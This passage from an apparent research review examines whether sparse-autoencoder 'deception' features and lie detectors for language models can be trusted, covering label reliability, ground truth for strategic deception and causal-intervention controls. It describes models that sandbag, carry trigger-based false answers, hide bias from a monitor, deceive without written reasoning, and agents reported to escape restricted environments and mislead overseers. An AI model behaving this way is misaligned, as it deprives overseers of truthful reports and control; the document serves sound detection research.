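The control suggests that labels can score well because even a random network responds consistently to the same word. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, and a label that names the word will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.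 The label scores did not reflect this difference, so a feature that responds only to the word "lie" could earn a "lying" label with a high score.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder:* the feature directions stay at their random starting values.
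- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the directions can change during training but must stay close to their starting values (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
- *Frozen encoder:* the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, basing each label on up to 15 of the feature's strongest activations. It then used the label to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature; half of them did. Korznikov and colleagues report that its accuracy was 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For one common SAE design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. The baselines also came close to fully trained SAEs on two other standard tests, finding features that predict a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

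The near tie is less damaging to labels than it may appear, because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was fully trained. Its decoder directions could also turn by up to 37 degrees. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Still, in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, that means thousands of convincing labels for features whose encoder directions are random.

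Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, which is a concern for anyone looking for a rare behaviour.

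### One label on many features

Even a correct label may not identify a particular feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels among 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The features had 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features in 18 places in the two models.

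McCann calls this descriptive collision. In this set, knowing a feature's label still leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it is, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). Features with the same label could also differ. In their notes, the experts described some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, others as active in scientific text or code, and others as predicting words such as "are".

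Detection scores do not reveal the problem, because the judge evaluates one feature at a time. The label "plural nouns" can score 0.95 on each of many features, even though it doesn't describe how they differ.

The most common labels in the set concern grammar, where a few short terms cover many features, so the 82% figure may not apply to safety-related labels. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often but did not measure this. Some collisions may be harmless, since a model may represent the same concept in several layers. The main risk is that an auditor reads that "the deception feature" was active and assumes there is only one, when a dozen features with that label might respond to different things.

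### Scores that depend on the test

Most researchers score a label once, on one sample of text. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores vary with the body of text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording. They used about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

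Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features do.

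| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.*

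Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing different passages from the same body of text changed them almost completely. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. Some of the variation between bodies of text may be legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. Differences in subject matter cannot explain the changes between two random draws, or the poor agreement between scores on two general collections of web text.

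Average scores don't show this instability. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. But for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in two random draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A developer who picks the three "deception" features with the best label scores might pick a different three after a second draw. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap among top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

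The test passages can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Most activating passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the strongest activation. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that did the original scoring reached 0.838.

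Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. The exact figure for the middle-token rule depends on that reconstruction, but a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969 without using their positions in the non-activating passages. Chen did not find that the judges used the middle-token shortcut, or that the shortcuts changed which features scored best. A high fuzzing score on such data is still weak evidence for the label, because a method that ignores the label can score higher.

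### Stricter tests for a "deception" label

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks the evidence for a feature's label. A label has weak support if it fits only selected passages that activate the feature. It has moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new passages, both those that activate the feature and those that don't. Strong support requires tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and the label must distinguish the feature from similar ones.

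**Held-out texts.** Testing a label on the passages used to write it is circular, but it can happen by accident. Chen found that a widely used labelling program used the same random seed to choose passages for writing labels and for testing them, so the model that wrote each feature's label had already been given 10 of the 50 activating test passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by taking the two sets from separate articles, and has two language models test each other's labels. If a "deception" label was based on passages from crime novels, it should also be tested on sales conversations and reports about software.

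Most scoring compares activating passages with random ones, which is too easy a test. A random passage about gardening doesn't help to show whether a feature's label should be "deception", "crime" or "conflict". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds hard negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. For a feature labelled "deception", these might include a passage about a spy lying to a guard. If the judge predicts from the label that the feature will be active there, the label is too broad. A feature used as an alarm should also be tested on harmless texts that resemble deception, to check whether it activates on them.

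A single average can hide a label's failure to reject boundary cases. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a label on how well it covers the feature's activations and how well it rejects boundary cases, and requires at least 0.8 on both. A label that scores 1.0 for coverage and 0.7 for rejection fails this rule, even though the harmonic mean of its scores is 0.82.

**Comparison with neighbouring features.** McCann's discrimination score tests whether a label can tell a feature from the features most like it. For feature f, the method picks k neighbours that are active on many of the same texts. For each neighbour g, it draws pairs of texts: t⁺, on which f is active and g is not, and t⁻, on which g is active and f is not. The judge J reads f's label E and estimates how likely the feature is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly, averaged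 over the neighbours:

S(f) = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E)]

Suppose the "deception" feature has two neighbours, one for secrets and one for fraud, and the judge is given four pairs for each. It ranks all four pairs correctly for secrets but only two for fraud, so the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The label distinguishes the feature from secrets, but the judge does no better than chance on fraud. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, which is practical for a few safety-related features but not for millions.

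McCann also proposes a correction that takes less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. If 101 features are labeled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to about 0.009. This penalizes repetition even when it is harmless, and because it counts only identical labels, changing a word or two would avoid the penalty.

Researchers usually find a deception feature by searching a large dictionary of features and keeping the best match. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A fair baseline therefore has to include the same search. Researchers could train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, search it for the best "deception" feature, and run the same tests on both features. If the random network's feature did as well on new texts and hard negatives,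 the label's score would not be evidence that the trained model had learned a concept of deception.

A simpler baseline is to give the judge a label from a different feature. If the score barely changes, the judge is not relying on the label. Even a label that passes all these tests describes texts *about* deception, and only experiments on models that are lying can show whether the feature is active when a model lies.

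### What defenders of SAEs reply

Much of the defence of SAEs comes from the papers that criticise them. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to distinguish what SAEs find in trained models from what they find in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

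Better tests do find a difference. Paulo and colleagues report that intervention scores for a trained SAE differed clearly from those for a random, untrained SAE and those for real features with randomly assigned labels. Korznikov and colleagues found a near tie in fact editing, but their baselines were partly trained, so the two results don't conflict. Chen built test passages without the position shortcut by cutting ordinary web text at random points. On these passages, one commercial judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. The right labels helped the judge predict activations, but its predictions were still far from precise.

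Defenders can also question how far the 2023 audit by Huang and colleagues applies to SAE features, because it tested neurons, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features get significantly higher label scores than neurons. No audit has yet repeated the test on a comparable sample of features with safety-related labels, so its error rates are best treated as a reason for caution about "deception" features, not as an estimate of how often their labels are wrong.

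A clear feature can also score low because its description is bad. *DECODE* notes that the usual scores do not distinguish such a feature from one with no clear meaning. The reputation feature is an example of a clear feature with a bad description, because its effect on the output is easier to describe than the texts that activate it. An auditor who discarded every feature with a low detection score would miss features like this one.

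The most modest defence of labels is that they help people search. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a reusable set of features can help researchers explore beyond the questions they started with. A wrong label wastes some of an auditor's time, provided the auditor reads the underlying texts before reporting anything. But a search by label can also miss a feature that tracks deception if its label is "formal business correspondence". Someone monitoring live traffic depends less on the label, since they can measure the feature's recall and false-positive rate directly.

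## What counts as a true example of deception?

To measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples are lacking for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label a transcript as strategic deception is to make a claim about what the model believed and wanted, but the transcript records only what the model wrote.

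They leave out other kinds of deception because developers already have tools for much of it. Flattery, for example, is visible in a model's outputs, so developers can measure it and adjust the training. A model that deceives strategically may recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case developers learn less from its behaviour and need a detector more.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986 for deception in animals:

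- *Passive deception* doesn't depend on what the deceiver does. A stick insect looks like a twig and can't stop looking like one.
- *Conditioned deception* responds to the situation, but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.
- *Tactical deception* happens because of its expected effect on someone's beliefs. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to think that her hand is strong, and to fold. If she expected him to see through it, she would play differently.

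Only tactical deception is strategic in the relevant sense. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably like the dog, while a model that does badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed is like the poker player.

To tell a habit from a tactic, an experimenter can change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. With a language model, the experimenter can rewrite the prompt so that the user already knows the truth or can check the answer, then compare the model's responses to the two versions.

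### Reflex or strategy?

One of the paper's examples is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The model summarises each application, and a second copy of the model uses the summary to make the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not penalise.

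The model may have planned to hide its bias from the monitor. Or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want further experiments before labelling the summaries deceptive or not.

The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe detected. If the trigger merely sets off a reflex, the probe may not work on a model that plans its deception. A test set that mixes reflexive and strategic falsehoods can hide this difference. If it contains 90 reflexive falsehoods and 10 strategic ones, a detector that catches all the reflexive ones and none of the strategic ones has a recall of 90%.

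### Roleplay or intent?

Models trained to be honest assistants rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers often put them in a story that calls for deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a large set of human-written scenarios to measure whether models lie under pressure. In one of them, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows about a security incident, and the building's regular power cuts could explain any gaps in the records. The President then asks whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are safe.

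In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President its word that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the system prompt. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its voice steady, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it treated the scene as real. If it was writing fiction, it was no more trying to deceive anyone than a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue.

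For further evidence, they asked several Google models whether such system prompts were likely to appear in actual use. All except Gemma, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it rarely gave those answers for the control set. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model may not assess whether a scene is realistic until someone asks.

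Another widely used test has the same ambiguity. The model plays a trading bot that receives a stock tip company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A false denial deceives the manager within the story, but the model may assume that the real user knows the denial is false.

A model that appears to deceive may sometimes just be following instructions. In an early version of a test by Kretschmar and colleagues, which they have since revised, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and claimed that the right answer would help them build a biological weapon. The user asked for only a single letter in reply. If a model got the question wrong here but right without the claim, the researchers could label its answer a lie. When Smith and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, the model frequently gave a wrong letter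 and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to fool the user would not have revealed this. Gemma may have been inclined to refuse but still followed the instruction to pick a letter, although it may also have been attempting a deception it couldn't sustain.

### Lie or changed belief?

Researchers often use a neutral conversation to establish what a model believes, then assume it still holds that belief during the test. Smith and colleagues checked this assumption by telling Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, its claim to be Qwen would be a lie.

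When the prompt plainly stated that the model was Qwen, getting the model to drop that claim was very hard, and took either persuasive evidence that the prompt was wrong or contrived requests like those people use to get round safety training. When the prompt was to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling the model to stop roleplaying was enough, as it almost always was for the MASK characters. The researchers conclude that the plain statement changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its answer was an honest mistake, and a test that labelled it a lie would penalise a detector for correctly not flagging it.

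Other prompts don't have this effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They measured the depth of a belief by whether the model applies it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. With a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible, the model used the false facts in tasks such as writing code for an oven. But it often abandoned them in debate, and its activations differed from those for genuine knowledge. The Qwen result, by contrast, rests on behaviour alone. Given both results, researchers have to check whether the model's beliefs have changed in each scenario they use.

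### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think that all of them have some value but that none removes the need to find out what the model believes.

Researchers could test only whether a model says something it believes is false, regardless of whether it intends to deceive. Examples of this are easier to produce, and an auditor could use a detector for such statements to check a model's answers about its earlier conduct. But three difficulties remain. First, a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Second, it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. Third, a prompt can change a model's beliefs about facts, just as it can change its beliefs about identity.

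**Labels from written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning states a plan to mislead the user, the answer can usually be labeled deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has another model label answers using a rubric that takes this reasoning into account. An answer counts as deceptive if, for example, it contradicts the reasoning and there is evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. Considering deception and then rejecting it doesn't count. When a plausible innocent explanation remains, the label is "none", which the rubric defines as insufficient evidence of deception, not confirmation of honesty.

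However, using "none" as ground truth puts deception that the model didn't write down among the honest examples. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could then get a perfect score by detecting only the language of scheming in the reasoning. It might miss a model that deceives without writing it down, which future models may be better able to do. They may do more of their thinking within a single pass through the network, put their reasoning in code, or reason without words.

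Researchers can build a "model organism", a model trained to have a known flaw, and test whether a detector finds the flaw. But fine-tuning acts directly on what a model does, so the model may learn the behaviour without the beliefs that would make it deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

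A more careful approach is to instil the belief first, by training the model on thousands of invented articles and textbooks in which it is true. Slocum and colleagues found that models often keep such beliefs when challenged in a debate, but abandon beliefs given to them in a prompt. Implausible beliefs remain fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Researchers therefore still have to test whether the training worked. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer rely on the simplest test, asking the model what it believes.

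When an agent runs programs or edits files, its actions may contradict what it says, which is better evidence of what it believes than conversation alone. But behavior outside a controlled experiment has more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Real cases have since become easier to find. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which agents escaped their restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people, while apparently aware that their overseers would object. Such awareness makes it less likely that the agents acted purely by reflex, but labeling a particular message deceptive still requires evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve by sending it.

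A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would want confirmation before halting a deployment because of an alarm. They don't predict that the detector will fail, but *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that even transfer between simpler kinds of lies isn't assured.

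### Why some researchers remain optimistic

The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, expects strategic deception to leave clearer traces inside a model than automatic false answers do. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the team accepts that a model could learn to answer "No" automatically when someone asks whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, a model probably has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is concealing it, and a detector could look for that information. This is a reason to expect detectors to work on strategic deception, but they still need to be tested on it.

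Some tests of lie detectors don't require anyone to label individual statements as lies. Smith and colleagues suggest using games in which lying sometimes helps a player win. Two equally capable players should each win about half the time, so if one receives a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is providing useful information. Researchers would have to rule out shortcuts. In the party game Werewolf, for example, a detector could do well by identifying the werewolves, who have the most reason to lie, instead of detecting lies.

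About 25 researchers discussed such tests at a meeting in February 2026, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). The group working on test design gave its top ranking to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and the other tries to expose it. The group also endorsed deception games, but gave low ratings to transcripts of models that had simply been told to lie. Almost all participants agreed that papers on deception detection must explain how they establish ground truth.

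The amount of ground truth needed depends on how a lie detector will be used. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will help auditors alongside other tools. For this, it may be enough to show that a model organism does something harmful and that the detector helps to catch it, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". To make such a claim, an auditor needs test cases in which researchers have established what the model believes.

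### Defining a knowing falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, adopt the first workaround and aim to detect knowing falsehoods. They say that this avoids many of the problems that Smith and colleagues raise, but not all of them. Let r be a model's final response in a transcript, C everything that comes before it (including any written reasoning), and S the set of statements that r asserts. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model M if

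Bel_M(¬s | C) for at least one s in S

A response is a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given the context. The statement doesn't have to actually be false. If a model wrongly believes that a shop is closed and tells a customer that it is open, the answer is a knowing falsehood even though it is true.

The definition is only as good as the evidence about belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that M believes a statement in context C if at least one of these holds:

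1. *Contextual evidence.* The context contains clear evidence for the statement. For example, the output of a test program shows three failures, and the model then reports that every test passed.
2. *Neutral elicitation.* The context contains some pressure that, given how M was trained, should push it to deny the statement. The researchers remove the pressure, change as little else as possible, and find that M now asserts the statement with high probability. The altered context must not contain a competing incentive.
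3. *Training-instilled belief.* M is known to predict a body of training text well, and could not do so without having internalised the statement. This covers common knowledge as well as beliefs that researchers have deliberately instilled.

A falsehood is *contextual* if the evidence against it is in the context, so anyone can label it from the transcript. All other falsehoods are *introspective*. Suppose researchers train only one of two models to have a certain hidden goal, and both models deny having it. The transcripts can be identical, even though only the trained model is lying. A dataset of contextual falsehoods is much easier to build because the same labels work for any competent model.

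The criteria settle some of the disputed cases. The guard's assurance to the President contradicts facts in the model's context, so it counts as a knowing falsehood whether or not the model believed the scene was real. The criteria can conflict on Gemini's claim to be Qwen. The system prompt is evidence that the model is Qwen, but the model learned in training that it is Gemini, and the definition doesn't rank the criteria.

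Instilled beliefs also require care because a model may hold a belief in one context but not in another. Some earlier work counts a statement as a lie if the model holds a contrary belief in any context, but Cooney and colleagues require that the model know the statement is false while making it. They trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of these models used the feminine form "je suis allée" when a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but said it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, the trained belief appeared in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

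Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both recognise that this kind of evidence leads to a circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something already requires a method of detecting the lie, so the test cases can include only lies that some method exposes, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning, which favours any detector that uses that reasoning. Similarly, if researchers used an SAE feature to establish what a model believed, they couldn't then use those cases to validate the feature.

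### What the definition leaves out

A model can deceive without asserting anything it believes to be false. The used-car seller from earlier could leave out the accident and say only that the car passed its last inspection. If that is true, the seller has not knowingly said anything false, but the buyer may well conclude that the car has never been damaged. The table compares the two definitions on four versions of the sale.

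| What the model does | Knowing falsehood | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Says that there was no accident, to secure the sale | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions only the inspection, so that the buyer will assume there was no accident | No | Yes |
| Says that there was no accident, then adds that this is untrue | Yes | No |
| Says that there was no accident, and believes it | No | No |

A detector for knowing falsehoods can therefore catch every falsehood in its own test set and still miss many attempts to mislead. Follow-up questions may help it catch some of them. If the buyer asks whether the seller has left out anything important and the model answers "No", the model has now made a false statement about the omission. Much of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data comes from adding such questions to existing conversations, for example by asking whether the model answered accurately.

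Labels can also miss falsehoods when they are based on the wrong statement. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks an AI assistant at a church whether the staff know of any rodents there. The model confirmed that they did, but invented reassuring details, including that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK compares each response with a single chosen statement, here that the staff knew about the rodents, so it labelled the answer honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition covers every statement in the response, but a labeller would still need evidence that the model believed the details were false.

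### From intentions to algorithms

Even with perfect labels, there might be nothing inside the model for a detector to find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) points out that "deceptive" belongs to a different level of description from "feature" or "activation". Calling a model deceptive means taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which is to predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Interpretability research instead describes the algorithm the system runs.

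Descriptions of the first sort are harder to justify for language models than for animals. Smith and colleagues note that an observer who knows any two of three things, an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, can often infer the third. A hungry dog that ignores a cupboard probably doesn't believe there is food in it. Researchers are usually unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. In a conversation the model's only actions are its words, so when it contradicts itself there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes.

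The simplest link between a model's internal variables and its intentional states would be a single variable for each state. Some models come close to this for refusal, which a direction in their activations reliably triggers. The label "deception" on an SAE feature suggests the same kind of link. Angelou and Smith describe several alternatives. Deception could be built out of simpler states, each with its own variable. The model could also use different mechanisms for deception depending on the wording of the question.

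In the hardest case, the representation is tacit, meaning that no part of the algorithm is dedicated to a pattern seen in behaviour. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can predict these attacks and prepare for them, yet the program may have no variable for them and may find each one afresh by searching through possible moves. Angelou and Smith compare looking for such a variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

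If deception is tacit, a model could regularly deceive people without having any feature that represents deception, and a monitor looking for such a feature would detect nothing. Angelou and Smith therefore propose studying the abilities that strategic deception is likely to need, such as modelling what the user believes, knowing whether a test is under way, and pursuing a goal over a long period. Models use many of these abilities in harmless tasks, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. Angelou and Smith write that it isn't clear to them what the research programme should be if these abilities are tacit too.

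## What must a causal intervention show?

Even if a model has a feature for deception and researchers have sound examples to test it on, the feature may accompany deceptive answers without helping to produce them. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model runs and observe the output. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they change the feature and what else changes with it.

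### Removing, adding and swapping

In the equations below, x is the model's activation and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product x · d is the feature's value, or how far the activation extends in that direction. (For an SAE feature, some experimenters use the strength that the encoder computes instead.)

*Ablation* removes this part of the activation:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

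Some researchers set a feature to its average value over a large set of texts rather than to zero, because zero may be an unusual value for the feature. They call this mean ablation. If the behaviour being studied then stops, that is evidence that the feature was necessary for it in the conditions tested.

*Steering* adds a multiple α of the direction:

x′ = x + αd

If the behaviour appears, the feature is enough to bring it about, given everything else in the model's state. This is evidence of sufficiency.

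An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, uses two inputs, A and B. The experimenter runs the model on B but gives the feature the value it takes on A:

x_B′ = x_B + (x_A · d − x_B · d) d

If the model now responds to B as it would to A, that is evidence that the feature mediates the effect of the difference between the two inputs on the output.

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), x_B = (3, 1) and x_A = (1, 5). The feature's value is 2.6 on B and 4.6 on A. Applied separately to x_B, ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), steering with α = 5 gives (6, 5), and the interchange gives (4.2, 2.6).

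In the used-car seller example, A could be a conversation where the model lies about the accident, and B a nearly identical one where it tells the truth. An experimenter could ablate the deception feature in A and check whether the lie disappears, steer with the feature in B and check whether a lie appears, or copy the feature's value from A to B. This last intervention, an interchange, at least uses a strength that the feature reaches on a real input.

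If ablating a feature doesn't change the model's behavior, that doesn't prove the model ignores the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a model partly compensated for an ablated component, by an amount that varied with the input. An ablation that does change behavior can also mislead. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other circuits that the region feeds into.

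Hu and colleagues therefore separate a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If a model stops lying when a feature is turned off, the feature might represent the intention to mislead, what the buyer believes, or a salesman's style. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to work out which behaviors should change under each explanation and which should not. For example, if the feature represents what the buyer believes, removing it should also make the model worse at explaining things to a confused customer.

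### Controls

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its behaviour, so experimenters need to compare the feature's effect with that of random directions of the same size. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes steering models with a feature chosen to increase refusals. When the researchers steered with a random feature instead, refusals almost vanished on both harmful and harmless prompts, so someone looking for a feature that suppresses refusals might have mistaken the random feature for one.

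Other models are less sensitive to random directions. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls behaviour by rotating activations within a plane. Planes made from two random directions had little or no effect on five of the six models tested and an erratic effect on the sixth. Because the effects vary, a fair comparison gives their range across many random directions rather than the effect of one. The same control works for ablation. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusal, compares ablating its selected SAE features with setting an equal number of randomly chosen ones to zero.

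A dose-response curve shows how the behaviour changes as the experimenter increases the feature's strength. The important part is the range of strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues' best-known demonstrations used five or ten times a feature's maximum, and other researchers have multiplied features by as much as 15. An effect that appears only at such strengths shows what the model can be pushed into, but is weak evidence of what the feature normally does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the strength that produces the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. That limit excludes strengths that reduce the model to gibberish, but a model can still write coherently in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

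Experimenters also have to measure side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steers models along traits such as openness, which have no obvious connection to refusal, and measures whether this changes how often attacks on their safety training succeed. Experimenters can summarise side effects by dividing the change in the target behaviour by the average size of the change in the other measured behaviours. If ablating a feature lowers the rate of lying by 30 percentage points and shifts the other behaviours by 3 points on average, the ratio is 10. A ratio near 1 suggests general damage to the model.

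The final test must use new prompts, because experimenters usually choose the feature, the layer and the strength by trying several and keeping what works. The refusal feature in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* raised refusals of harmful requests less on the WildGuard prompts than on the other prompt sets. Lastly, a second method that rests on different assumptions should give the same answer, because an intervention can pass all the other controls and still work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

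### States the model never reaches

Swapping a value from one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. They also measured three common techniques, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

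The shift is harmless if it has no effect on what the later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour by another mechanism, or causes changes that nobody is checking for. How much this matters depends on what the intervention is meant to show. A developer who only wants to control a model may not mind an unnatural mechanism, but an auditor who wants to explain what the model did can't rely on one.

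Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an interchange can mislead in this way. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

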